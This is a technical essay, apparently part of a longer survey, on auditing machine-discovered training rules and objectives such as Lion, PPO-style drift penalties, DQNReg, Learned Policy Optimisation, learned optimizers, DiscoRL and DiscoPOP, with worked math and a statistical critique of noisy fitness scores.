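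Training noise may also be heavy-tailed, with rare errors so large that the variance is infinite. Sfyraki and Wang handled this case by changing the algorithm to clip large gradients. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves convergence for Lion without that change, but only if λ ≤ (1 − 2^(−1/T))/η. For a run of 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, λ can be at most 0.069, well below the 0.4602 in the discovered program. Under this condition, decay alone could at most halve a weight over the whole run, and a weight starting at zero could get no more than halfway to the limit that decay places on its size. The theorem therefore covers only runs in which that limit hardly matters, so an auditor can't rely on it for a run with strong decay.

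Researchers have also used the constrained account to design new optimizers. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) adapts the Lyapunov function to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that treats weights as matrices, and *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between Lion and Muon steps. *Cautious Weight Decay* treats the box constraint as a defect, because the problem the optimizer solves changes with λ, and proposes a different form of weight decay.

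### Conditions on a penalty: mirror learning

For Lion, the proof came after the rule. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, worked in the other direction and proved a theorem about every reinforcement-learning rule of a certain form. At each update the agent picks the new policy that maximises

expected advantage − drift,

where the drift function (the penalty on leaving the current policy) must satisfy three conditions:

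- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the new policy equals the current one.
- Its gradient is zero there too.

There are also technical requirements, such as that the average drift varies continuously with the policies. If all of them hold, the agent's expected return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best achievable return.

PPO, the most widely used hand-designed rule of this kind, shows how to apply the conditions. With r for the policy ratio and A for the advantage, its drift is the average, over actions drawn from the current policy, of

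max(0, (r − clip(r)) · A),

where clip(r) moves r to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 the penalties are as follows.

| Ratio r | r − clip(r) | Penalty if A = +1 | Penalty if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The penalty applies only when the policy has moved far in the direction the advantage favours, and it cancels any further gain. At r = 1.5 and A = +1, the agent gets 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, the same as at r = 1.2. The conditions hold in general, not just for the six entries. The penalty is the maximum of zero and another quantity, so it is never negative. Because r − clip(r) is zero from r = 0.8 to r = 1.2, the penalty is also zero and flat at r = 1.

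A programmer or a search could easily omit the maximum with zero. Without it, the penalty is still zero and flat at r = 1, but at r = 0.5 and A = +1 it becomes −0.3, a bonus for making a good action rarer. The agent's total there is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the same as at r = 0.8, so no gradient raises the good action's probability again. A test near r = 1 would not reveal the error.

A penalty of 0.1 · |r − 1| fails differently. It is never negative and is zero at r = 1, but it has a kink there. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. Any shift towards the better action adds a penalty twice as large as the gain, so the agent never changes its policy. Its return never falls, but it stays below the optimum. Squaring r − 1 instead of taking its absolute value would fix this.

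Kuba and colleagues also discuss an early variant of PPO that performed poorly. It penalised the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance between policies, and raised or lowered the penalty's coefficient after each update depending on how far the policy had moved. The penalty meets all three conditions for any fixed coefficient, but changing the coefficient makes the penalty jump, which breaks the continuity requirement. Kuba and colleagues say this explains the poor performance, and they point out that a version with a fixed coefficient did well. That is plausible, but the conditions are sufficient for success, not necessary, so breaking one removes the guarantee without showing that training will fail.

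### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem applies to an exact update, in which the agent knows the true advantage of every action, visits every state with some probability, and finds the best new policy at each step. A real agent estimates advantages from samples and takes a few gradient steps on a network. Kuba and colleagues tested the theory on three toy games, with one random seed per game and algorithm, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much of the guarantee holds under approximation. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the proof, which gives some reassurance about the mathematics but not about the effect of approximation.

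The theorem also takes the reward as given. In one of the toy games, the agent picks one of five actions, with rewards 10, 0, 1, 0 and 5. If a typo had changed the 5 to 50, the same theorem would guarantee convergence to the fifth action.

The conditions also don't separate good rules from mediocre ones. A drift of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and rules that satisfy them can differ greatly in how much data they need. A search is therefore still useful once the conditions are in place, and Lu and colleagues built them into their drift network.

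One consequence of the theorem covers a whole training run. Each update improves the return by at least a fixed multiple of its drift, so the total drift over the run is finite. In a toy game where the best return is about 9.7 and the multiple is 1, an agent that starts with a return of zero can accumulate a total drift of at most about 9.7. Kuba and colleagues suggest using a cost that the designer wants to limit, such as risk, as the drift function. Auditors rarely have a bound on the training outcome that follows from the form of the rule, although, like the theorem, it assumes exact updates.

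### Two evolved losses for overestimated values

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, offer explanations and measurements in place of a theorem. Their search evolved losses for agents that learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The standard loss, DQN, is δ², where

δ = Q − Y and Y = reward + γM.

M is the highest estimate for any action in the next state, taken from an older copy of the network, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Because the estimates are noisy, M tends to be too high, and the error carries over into the next round of targets.

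The search started from DQN and evaluated about 20,000 programs of up to 20 operations. Co-Reyes and colleagues single out two of the results:

DQNReg = δ² + 0.1 · Q

DQNClipped = max(Q, δ² + Y) + max(Q − Y, γM²).

"Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" explains both DQNReg and DQNClipped as ways of holding Q down. DQNReg always adds a penalty for high estimates, while DQNClipped minimises Q when Q is larger than δ² + Y. As evidence, the paper compares the estimates with true values computed from a hand-made optimal policy. DQN often overestimated the true values, whereas both new losses underestimated them, and DQNReg's estimates never reached them.

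For DQNReg, algebra gives more than this. Completing the square yields

δ² + 0.1Q = (Q − (Y − 0.05))² + terms that do not depend on Q.

Training treats Y as a constant, so the gradient is exactly that of DQN with every target lowered by 0.05. Since Y contains the reward, DQNReg is equivalent to DQN with the reward at every step reduced by 0.05. This equivalence holds for all inputs and any network. It explains why the estimates stay below the true values: with γ = 0.99, the gap in a task that never ends is 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5.

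It also shows that a penalty on each step rewards agents for ending the episode sooner, which the term "regularization" does not suggest. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward, and γ is 0.99. At 19 steps from the goal, walking there is worth −0.035 and stepping into the lava −0.05, so the agent should walk. At 20 steps, walking is worth −0.084, so the lava is the better choice. DQNReg did well in the small lava grid on which Co-Reyes and colleagues tested it, where the goal is close.

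The equivalence also casts some doubt on Co-Reyes and colleagues' explanation. Subtracting the same amount from every target lowers the average estimate, but it doesn't remove the noise that makes one action look better than another. The gains may come partly from the per-step penalty itself, which suits tasks where the agent should reach a goal quickly. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning the coefficient of Q for each environment, but this changes the reward, because the penalty is half that coefficient.

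DQNClipped is harder to describe. The condition Q > δ² + Y is the same as δ > δ², which holds only when δ is between 0 and 1. For estimates that are too high by more than 1, this term has the same slope as ordinary DQN, so it does not single out the worst overestimates. When δ is between 0 and 1, the slope is 1, compared with 2δ for DQN, so the correction is stronger than DQN's for δ below 0.5 and weaker for δ above 0.5.

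The loss can cause underestimation or overestimation, depending on the noise in the target. Suppose M is above 1, which keeps the other term of the loss constant here, and the target alternates evenly between two values. If they lie 0.2 above and below their mean, Q settles 0.2 below the mean. If they lie 0.6 above and below, Q settles 0.1 above it. Multiplying all rewards by a constant could therefore turn underestimation into overestimation, or the reverse. In the runs that Co-Reyes and colleagues measured, DQNClipped behaved like plain DQN about 95 percent of the time, and the case that minimises Q was most common early on. Those measurements support their account for the environments they used, but the formula doesn't support it in general.

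### What made the proofs possible

All these rules have few inputs. PPO's penalty depends on a ratio and an advantage, and DQNReg depends on an estimate and a target, so a person can cover every case with a short argument. The only state Lion carries from one step to the next is its momentum, which is updated in one line of the code. Because of that momentum, the quantity that always falls cannot be the loss itself.

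Each rule was also close to an existing theory. Lion turned out to be a Frank–Wolfe method, and DQNReg to be DQN with a different reward. When Co-Reyes and colleagues ran their search on a single balancing task, it produced DQN's loss without the discount γ. Anyone who knows the theory can see the danger, because without a discount, a steady reward in an endless task has infinite value.

A short formula is not enough by itself to prove how a learning rule will behave. DiscoPOP has one input and no state, but its effect on a batch depends on how the preference pairs share the model's weights.

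Some of the work of proving these properties may become automatic. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) describes software that turns an existing convergence proof, often a computer-assisted one, into a Lyapunov-style proof. It reports four new proofs of this kind. The user supplies the algorithm as code, so the method needs a rule that someone can write down.

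## Auditing an objective stored in a neural network

An auditor who has only a network's weights can compute the exact slope at any chosen input, but the result holds only for that input.

Some methods cover more inputs than others. A designer can build a property into the network's structure so that it holds for every input, whatever the weights are. A plot of the network's full response covers nearly as much, but is practical only when there are very few input variables. Changing an input or removing part of the network gives firm evidence about that one change. Analysing internal dynamics helps with networks that have memory, though mainly near certain states. Fitting a formula to the network is the weakest method, because a proof about the formula may not hold for the network.

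### A penalty with a guarantee built in

The drift network that Lu and colleagues trained in 2022 is called Learned Policy Optimisation, and they used several of these methods on it. Its output depends on two numbers, the policy ratio r and the advantage A. The advantages are rescaled within each batch of data, so A = −1 does not stand for a fixed amount of reward. From r and A the researchers compute eight inputs:

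1 − r, (1 − r)², log r, (log r)², and each of these four multiplied by A.

The inputs feed 128 hidden units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A final layer combines the units into one number, n(r, A). The penalty on the new policy is the average, over actions drawn from the old one, of

f(r, A) = max(0, n(r, A) − 0.000001 + PPO's penalty).

PPO's penalty is the clipped expression from the previous section. If all 1,152 weights were zero, the rule would be identical to PPO except for the tiny constant, so the search started close to a rule that already worked. The search ran for 672 generations on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

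The mirror learning theorem requires a drift that is never negative, and that is both zero and flat where the policies are equal. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the drift from being negative. At r = 1 all eight inputs are zero, and the network has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), so n and the penalty are also zero.

The penalty's flatness at r = 1 depends on the subtracted constant. Near r = 1, the inputs 1 − r and log r change roughly in proportion to the change in r, so n usually has a nonzero slope there. Subtracting one millionth makes the expression inside the maximum slightly negative at r = 1 and for a short distance on either side, so the penalty is exactly zero over that range. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) attributes the guarantee to the missing biases and the choice of inputs, but these ensure only that the penalty is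 zero at r = 1, and without the subtraction it could have a kink there.

The flat stretch can be extremely short. Suppose the search had found weights for which n is 2(r − 1)A near r = 1. The penalty would meet all three conditions, but it would outweigh the gain from any update larger than about one part in a million. An agent choosing between two equally likely actions, with advantages of +1 and −1, would raise the better action's probability from 50 percent to 50.000025 percent in one exact update, and would need roughly 40,000 updates to reach 51 percent. The theorem would still guarantee convergence. The search would have discarded such weights because their agents score badly, so an auditor has to rely on the fitness score, not the architecture, for evidence of how fast agents learn.

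### Reading the plots

The penalty depends on only two numbers, so Lu and colleagues could draw the local incentive as a heat map. It shows the slope of the agent's objective (the advantage term minus drift) with respect to r. Where the slope is positive, an update makes the action more likely.

Learned Policy Optimisation, whose objective is stored in a neural network, has two features that PPO lacks. The first, called rollback, applies to actions with a negative advantage. PPO stops lowering such an action's probability once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. In roughly the same region, Learned Policy Optimisation raises the probability again, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. The second, called cautious optimism, applies to actions with a positive advantage. PPO stops rewarding further increases in the ratio above 1 + ε. The network continues to reward them, but with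 a weakening incentive that fades out for the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

Both features spread probability over more actions. On Ant, agents trained with the network kept a higher policy entropy, a measure of that spread, than agents trained with PPO. The objective has no entropy term, so an auditor who looked only for an explicit exploration bonus would have missed this effect.

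The heat map also has narrow spikes near r = 1, where a good action has become slightly rarer or a bad one slightly more common. Lu and colleagues suspect that the spikes are artifacts of the network's design, because adding them to the hand-written formula did not improve performance. The architecture supports this, since a tanh unit without a bias is steepest when its input is zero, which happens at r = 1 for every unit. LPO-Zero, a version trained from scratch, used units without such a steepest point, and its map has no spikes. The spikes also look harmless, because the penalty is zero at r = 1 and can only rise from there, so it pushes the ratio back in the direction that the advantage favours. But they still affect the training of any model that uses the network, so an audit has to include them.

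A heat map covers only a limited range of r and A, and a grid fine enough to look smooth would not show a flat stretch one hundred-thousandth wide. An auditor who has the weights can partly make up for this, because the weights limit how quickly the function can change between grid points. With only two inputs, evaluating the function on a grid of a million points takes little compute.

### The formula written from the plots

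Lu and colleagues then wrote a formula with the same two features and called it Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its drift is

max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 · tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) when A ≥ 0,

max(0, A · log r − 0.6 · tanh(A · log r / 0.6)) when A < 0.

The formula meets the flatness condition more convincingly than the network does. For small u, u − tanh(u) is about u³/3, so the penalty rises very slowly from r = 1 and needs no added constant.

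Differentiating the agent's objective with respect to r gives the incentive. For a positive advantage and r above 1, the slope is A/cosh²((r − 1)A/2), which is always positive and shrinks as r grows. At r = 2 the slope is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 and 0.54 for an advantage of 3, so the action with the larger advantage gets the weaker incentive. For a negative advantage and r below 1, the slope is A · (1 − tanh²(A · log r / 0.6)/r), which changes sign. The table compares the formula with PPO at ε = 0.2.

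| Ratio r | PPO, A = +1 | Formula, A = +1 | PPO, A = −1 | Formula, A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.34 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | −1 | −1 |

At r = 0.7 and A = −1, PPO has stopped making the action less likely, but the formula still does so. The formula starts making the action more likely again when r falls to 0.41 for an advantage of −0.5, 0.56 for −1 and 0.70 for −2. The advantage must be about −3.9 for this reversal to happen at r = 0.8, where PPO stops. Lu and colleagues say the network lowers r to 1 − ε and then encourages it to stay "precisely around that value". If so, the formula lets moderately bad actions become much rarer in one update than the network does.

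Rollback also applies to one update at a time, because r always compares the new policy with the one just before the update. The formula therefore slows the fall in an action's probability but doesn't stop it. If an action's advantage stays at −1 and each update takes the ratio to 0.56, five updates cut the action's probability to about 5.5 percent of its starting value.

Across ten random seeds per environment, the formula matched the network's performance, and both beat PPO in most of the simulated robot tasks. Ant was the only robot used in search or tuning. Agents trained with the formula also kept the higher entropy. However, Lu and colleagues compare the two response surfaces by eye and give no numerical distance between them. Similar returns are weak evidence of similar incentives, because different penalties can produce robots that walk equally well.

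Even so, the formula helps an auditor, who can calculate its turning points exactly instead of estimating them from a colour scale. Software can now do the fitting too, as in the distillation that Goldie and colleagues tested.

### Networks that can slope only one way

A network can also have a preference loss with a guaranteed sign, which the readable DiscoPOP loss lacks. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched for such losses by generalizing the derivation of DPO. That derivation measures the distance from the reference model in a particular way, and the logarithm in ρ is a consequence. A different measure of distance, generated by a function called a mirror map, replaces the logarithm with another increasing function h. In one version of their framework, training maximises

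ψ(p_chosen) + λ · g(h(p_chosen) − h(p_rejected)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The first term rewards imitation of the chosen answer, and the second rewards preferring it to the rejected one.

The functions ψ, g and h can each be a small network with one input and 126 hidden units. All weights are zero or positive, and every hidden unit applies a function that never decreases, so each network's output never falls when its input rises. If λ is positive, the objective therefore never falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely. An auditor can rule out DiscoPOP's reversed start from these constraints alone, without inspecting individual weights.

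The search used a control task in which a simulated ant that could already walk had to learn, from 1,280 pairs of recorded runs, to walk without one of its legs. To imitate poor data, Alfano and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels. With 30 percent flipped, agents trained with DPO scored 1,519 on average, and those trained with the best hand-designed baseline scored 2,049. Agents trained with an objective discovered on that dataset scored 3,417. An agent trained directly on the task's reward scored about 3,900.

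The researchers could recover a formula for some of the learned objectives from plots alone. When they fixed g to the function used in DPO and searched for the rest, they got either DPO itself or close variants of CPO, an existing hand-designed loss. When the search could also choose g, the objectives looked unfamiliar. Hand-designed losses push hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but these learned objectives kept pushing hard, or pushed harder, on pairs that it already ranked correctly.

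On language models, the objectives that had rediscovered CPO performed much like CPO, while those with a learned g did poorly. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the latter overfit the ant task, where the recorded runs cover the possible situations far better than a preference dataset covers possible text. They also note that the learned functions had been used only on inputs between −14 and −8 and had a less regular shape elsewhere. The guarantee about the sign still held, but it doesn't limit the size of the push. An auditor could have found the irregular region with little effort by plotting each one-input function over the range that the language model would produce.

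TA-MPO, a loss the researchers wrote by hand based on their reading of the plots, did transfer successfully to language models. It starts with imitation and gradually shifts to a preference loss that keeps training the model on a pair even after the model ranks it correctly. On AlpacaEval, with answers compared against GPT-4's, a Mistral model trained with the best version of TA-MPO won 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for DPO. That version had the highest win rate on all three combinations of model and dataset, but on only two after a correction for answer length.

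This result only partly confirms the researchers' reading of the networks, because they added the gradual shift themselves. They tested the other ingredients separately, with mixed results. With a Gemma model, a larger margin, which makes the push last longer, raised the win rate from 30.5 to 33.6 percent on one dataset and left it at about 27.5 percent on the other. Adding the imitation term brought no gain on the first dataset but raised the win rate to 35.1 percent on the second. Good training results from a hand-written loss can't establish that its author understood the network that inspired it.

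### One input and a memory

Learned optimizers are harder to plot, even with a single input. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to replace optimizers such as Adam. The network receives the gradient for one weight of the model in training and returns the change to that weight. It also carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next, so the same gradient can lead to different changes depending on earlier gradients.

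Their first tool was a plot of the change in the weight against the gradient, with the optimizer's state frozen. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends. A person can compare a learned optimizer's plots with these curves to recognise the same behaviour, one state at a time.

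To find out how the state moves, the researchers searched for fixed points, states that the network leaves unchanged when the gradient is zero. Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the dynamics well, and it separates into independent running averages of the form

v ← κv + αg + constant.

Here g is the gradient, and the computer calculates each κ and α from the network's slopes at the fixed point. If κ is 0.9, a gradient has 35 percent of its original effect after ten steps. This is ordinary momentum, except that a network can contain several running averages of the gradient with different decay rates.

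They applied the tools to the best optimizer trained on each of four tasks: linear regression, minimizing a two-variable test function with a curved valley (Rosenbrock), training an 8,577-parameter network to classify a toy dataset, and training an 82,250-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST). Each learned optimizer had a lower average training loss than carefully tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam.

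| Mechanism | Where the analysis found it |
|---|---|
| Momentum | All four tasks; one or two running averages on three of them, several on MNIST |
| Soft gradient clipping | Strongest on the Rosenbrock function, hardly used in linear regression |
| Learning-rate schedule (a warm-up, then a decay) | Linear regression and MNIST |
| Smaller learning rate after large gradients | All four tasks, with a different internal mechanism on MNIST |
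| Different learning rates for layers and parameter types | MNIST only, from correlations |

The dynamics help explain what the plots alone do not, which is why the learning rate falls after large gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at a constant non-zero value and found where the state settled. Across many gradient values, these resting points formed an S-shaped curve, and the plotted line was shallower for states near the ends of the curve. A run of large gradients therefore moves the state to a region where the learning rate is smaller. Adam has a similar effect, but it achieves this by dividing its update by the square root of an average of squared gradients.

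Their most convincing test used an optimizer for linear regression whose training they had stopped early. Its dynamics had one dominant running average, whose κ and α matched the best momentum settings for the task. When they ran only that average, it behaved almost exactly like the full network. This is strong causal evidence that the average explains the optimizer's behavior, but at that stage the optimizer performed no better than momentum. With more training it began to outperform momentum, and no one has explained the extra performance as completely.

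The MNIST optimizer, trained on the most realistic of the tasks, was also the hardest to analyze. Its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points instead of at a single point. Beyond a certain gradient size, a larger gradient produces a smaller step. The researchers saw this with several random seeds and called its benefit, if any, a mystery. They also said they lacked "a holistic picture" of how the separate mechanisms fit together.

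The linear approximation also has limited use in an audit because it is accurate near fixed points, while a training failure is likely to involve large gradients and unusual states. The frozen-state plots still apply in those conditions, but each covers only one state in a continuous, high-dimensional space.

### Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL

The networks that define whole reinforcement-learning rules have many inputs and a memory. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced the earliest one discussed here, Learned Policy Gradient. In every situation, an agent trained with it outputs action probabilities and a vector of 30 numbers between 0 and 1, whose meaning nobody specifies. For each step of experience, the rule receives the reward, an end-of-episode flag, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the prediction vectors for the current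 and next situations. The rule processes the experience backwards, so its output for one step depends on what happened later.

The rule returns two targets per step. One is a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action. The other is a vector towards which the agent's predictions should move. An auditor can run the rule on any recorded experience and read off the local incentive for each action, but it is hard to determine what the number would have been for other experience.

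By design, the rule never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so it can't treat two actions differently if their rewards, probabilities, predictions and surrounding steps are the same. But the agent computes its predictions from observations, so they can still give the rule information about what the agent observed.

The 2020 paper investigates what the predictions came to represent. The researchers held an agent's policy fixed in a small grid world and let the rule update only the predictions. In some entries of the vector, large values appeared near rewards and then spread to neighbouring squares, as the true expected future reward does. A separate regression could estimate that expected reward from the vector for several discount factors. When two agents started with different random predictions, the predictions converged. The paper concludes that the rule has found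 its own version of a value function and updates it by bootstrapping, which means using later predictions to correct earlier ones.

A regression of this kind shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the rule uses it. The paper's ablation is more direct evidence of use. A variant called LPG-V was given an ordinary value function and had to discover only how to update the policy. It did much worse than the full rule and was not clearly better than A2C, a standard hand-designed method. The discovered predictions therefore matter, but the ablation compares two separately trained rules. Removing the predictions from the finished rule would have tested how that rule itself works.

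DiscoRL extends this approach. Its network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's outputs then move towards these targets. The released version, Disco103, comes from a search over 103 games, and one of its prediction vectors has 600 entries. On DiscoRL's project page, Oh and colleagues say that the discovered predictions identify important features of upcoming events on moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the agent's policy.

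This tells an auditor roughly what some of the predictions are about, but much less than is known about Learned Policy Optimisation, where every pair of inputs has a known incentive. If the vector predicts a large reward three steps ahead, the rule might make the current action more likely, change how much the agent explores, or only improve earlier predictions. To find out which, an auditor would have to change that prediction while holding everything else constant, and repeat the test in many contexts, since the response may depend on the other entries. Anyone can run such tests because the weights are public, but they could not produce a complete plot however many they ran.

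The 2026 studies that reuse the released rule measure how well agents learn and do not examine how the rule works internally. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents with Disco103 on six standard tasks for 4 million steps each. DQN did better on four. On a version of Breakout in which the agent reads the console's memory, Disco103's agents averaged 1.55 points and DQN's 9.18. A rule of the same design with random weights reached 1.42. The agents were much smaller and their training much shorter than in DiscoRL's own Atari evaluation, and either difference may explain the failure. If the rule were a formula, an auditor could at least look for a term that depends on the length of training or the size of the predictions.

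On Gaspard's randomly generated games, agents trained with his untrained rule scored about the same as agents that acted at random. In Learned Policy Optimisation, by contrast, a network of zeros would leave a version of PPO with a known guarantee. DiscoRL's structure provides no such starting point, so nearly everything an auditor wants to know depends on the weights.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also tested the rule in tasks with a partner. In a navigation task with an already trained partner that stayed fixed, Disco103 produced an average team gain of 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, gained 1.00. This result can help a user decide whether to apply the rule to teams, but it doesn't show which part of the rule failed.

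### The number of inputs and the role of memory

These cases do not divide neatly into readable code and unreadable networks.

| Rule | Form | Input at each step | Memory | What an auditor can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | Code | One number, ρ | None | The whole curve |
| Mirror-map functions, Alfano and colleagues | Networks | One number each | None | The whole curve, with a guaranteed direction |
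| Learned Policy Optimisation, Lu and colleagues | Network | Two numbers, r and A | None | The whole surface, to the resolution of the grid |
| Lion | Code | A gradient and a weight | One number per weight | Every case, by proof |
| Learned optimizers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Networks | One gradient | A state of many numbers | One curve per state; the dynamics near fixed points |
| Learned Policy Gradient | Network | 64 numbers | Carried backwards through the experience | Selected cases |

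The number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values per input, a function of two inputs needs 100 evaluations. The 64 numbers that Learned Policy Gradient receives at a single step would need 10⁶⁴, and its output also depends on later steps. Many of those combinations never occur in practice, so an auditor could sample realistic ones. The result would be a statistical description of the sampled experience.

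The learned optimizers show that memory can make a rule hard to audit even when it has few inputs. They have only one input, fewer than Learned Policy Optimisation, but nobody can draw their complete response because the curve changes with the state. Lion also has a memory, but it is a single running average with a known update, which made a proof possible. The difficulty of an audit depends on how many numbers a rule carries forward and how simply it changes them.

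A rule with dozens of inputs and a long memory would still pose these difficulties if it were written as code, but a reader can often see that a variable never affects a certain line, or that the rule uses two inputs only through their difference. Either finding reduces the range of inputs that needs testing. In a trained network, every input usually affects every output at least slightly, so such simplifications have to be built into the network's design.

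Restricting the inputs may reduce performance. Lu and colleagues thought that the inputs they left out could help in some applications, and the poor results of LPG-V suggest that some rules need predictions without a fixed meaning to work well. The evidence that inputs and memory matter as much as form is also indirect, since the large networks and the short programs in the table do different jobs. Only Learned Policy Optimisation exists both as a network and as a formula meant to do the same job, and plots of the network showed both main incentives before anyone wrote the formula.

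## Testing a discovered objective in training runs

A trained model's behavior depends on the data, the starting model and the optimizer as well as the loss. The fitness score used to select the loss also matters, because a search removes only failures that lower that score. In the DiscoPOP search, Lu and colleagues trained each candidate at β = 0.05 for roughly 110 updates (two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, with 128 pairs per update). A loss that ruined a model after 1,000 updates could still have been selected, and an auditor could not tell from the loss's code or weights how short the trial was.

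### How much of DiscoPOP's fitness is noise

Each candidate objective was used in one training run, and the trained model was tested once on MT-Bench. The model answered 80 questions and a follow-up to each, and GPT-4 marked the 160 answers out of 10. The average mark was the candidate's fitness. DiscoPOP scored 7.916 and DPO 7.888, a difference of about 4.5 marks in total out of a possible 1,600.

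Two models trained with the same loss can differ in score by more than this. Hugging Face's official DPO model, which follows the same recipe, scored 7.810, or 0.078 less than the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained. Their search log contains two more near-copies of DPO. One subtracts 0.1 from ρ before applying the DPO loss. This changes the slope by at most about 0.5 percent on any pair, yet the model scored 7.709. The other weights pairs by their position in the batch. Each GPU processed two pairs at a time, so the weights were always 0.47 and 0.53. That model scored 7.872.

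These four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Four runs give only a rough estimate, but if that estimate is close, one DPO run would beat another by 0.028 or more about 40 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.028, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would require about 130 runs of each loss. At half an hour per run on eight GPUs, that is 65 hours of training per loss.

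GPT-4 treated the scores as informative and sometimes misread them. It wrote that the version with 0.1 subtracted, which had scored 7.709, "outperformed the hinge and ipo losses", which had higher scores of 7.881 and 7.840. It then wrote that a mixture of the logistic and hinge losses had slightly outperformed DPO, although the mixture had scored 7.738. The search could still make progress because some candidates, including one that scored 6.425, were bad enough to stand out from the noise.

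Picking the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose n candidates are equally good and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score then exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54σ when n is 10, 1.87σ when n is 20, and 2.51σ when n is 100. If σ is 0.08 and 100 candidate losses are all as good as DPO, the one with the highest score would appear 0.20 better than DPO on average.

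Many of the roughly 100 candidates were clearly worse than DPO, so a fairer calculation assumes that only 20 matched it. If DPO's true score is 7.82, the average of the four runs, the best of those 20 would score 7.97 on average. The highest fitness in the actual search was 7.978. The search could easily have produced that score without finding anything better than DPO, but a real improvement of a few hundredths could also have produced it.

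Retraining the winners and using only the new scores removes this bias. When Li and colleagues did this for nine of their evolved reinforcement-learning programs, seven scored lower than they had during selection.

### The held-out scores

DiscoPOP did not have the highest fitness, so the calculation for the best of 100 does not apply to it directly. But Lu and colleagues chose it from seven discovered losses partly because of its results on other tasks, so those results also have some selection bias, though less.

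One task in the table was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two answers to the same instruction. The opponent was either GPT-4 or the starting model before preference training. The other task was summarizing Reddit posts. It used 694 test posts, and the opponent was either a human-chosen summary or the starting model's summary. The length-corrected rates adjust for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

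| Win rate, percent (± one standard error) | DPO, new run | DPO, official model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
| The same, length-corrected | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
| AlpacaEval, against the starting model | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 79.27 ± 1.24 |
| The same, length-corrected | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
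| Summaries, against human-chosen ones | 88.27 ± 1.07 | – | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| The same, length-corrected | 82.82 | – | 81.88 |
| Summaries, against the starting model | 54.38 ± 1.52 | – | 53.46 ± 1.52 |
| The same, length-corrected | 54.64 | – | 55.10 |

The paper's introduction highlights a rise from 11.23 to 13.21 percent, but this is 1.4 times the combined standard error of the two figures, which is too little to rule out chance. The two length-corrected leads on AlpacaEval are stronger, at 2.1 and 4.2 combined standard errors.

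However, these errors reflect only the choice of test questions, not how much the model would change if it were retrained. The two DPO models give some idea of that variation. Their length-corrected rates differ by 1.9 points against GPT-4 and by 3.5 points against the starting model. DiscoPOP leads the new DPO run by 2.0 and 1.8 points in the same comparisons. One DiscoPOP model is not enough to attribute either lead to the loss with any confidence.

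DiscoPOP beats both DPO models in all four AlpacaEval rows. This is some evidence in its favor, but weaker evidence than four separate wins would be, because the same model produced the answers in every row.

On summarization, DiscoPOP is slightly behind DPO in three of the four rows, and both differences in the uncorrected rates are well within the error. The paper reports errors of 0.00 for the length-corrected rates. The table omits those errors because they can't be realistic with 694 test posts.

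The held-out tasks also share a weakness with the fitness score, because a version of GPT-4 judged all of them. A loss that taught the model to write in a way GPT-4 likes, without improving the answers, could do well on all three. Only the IMDb experiment used a different kind of scorer, a sentiment classifier, and DiscoPOP's failures at extreme β appeared in that experiment.

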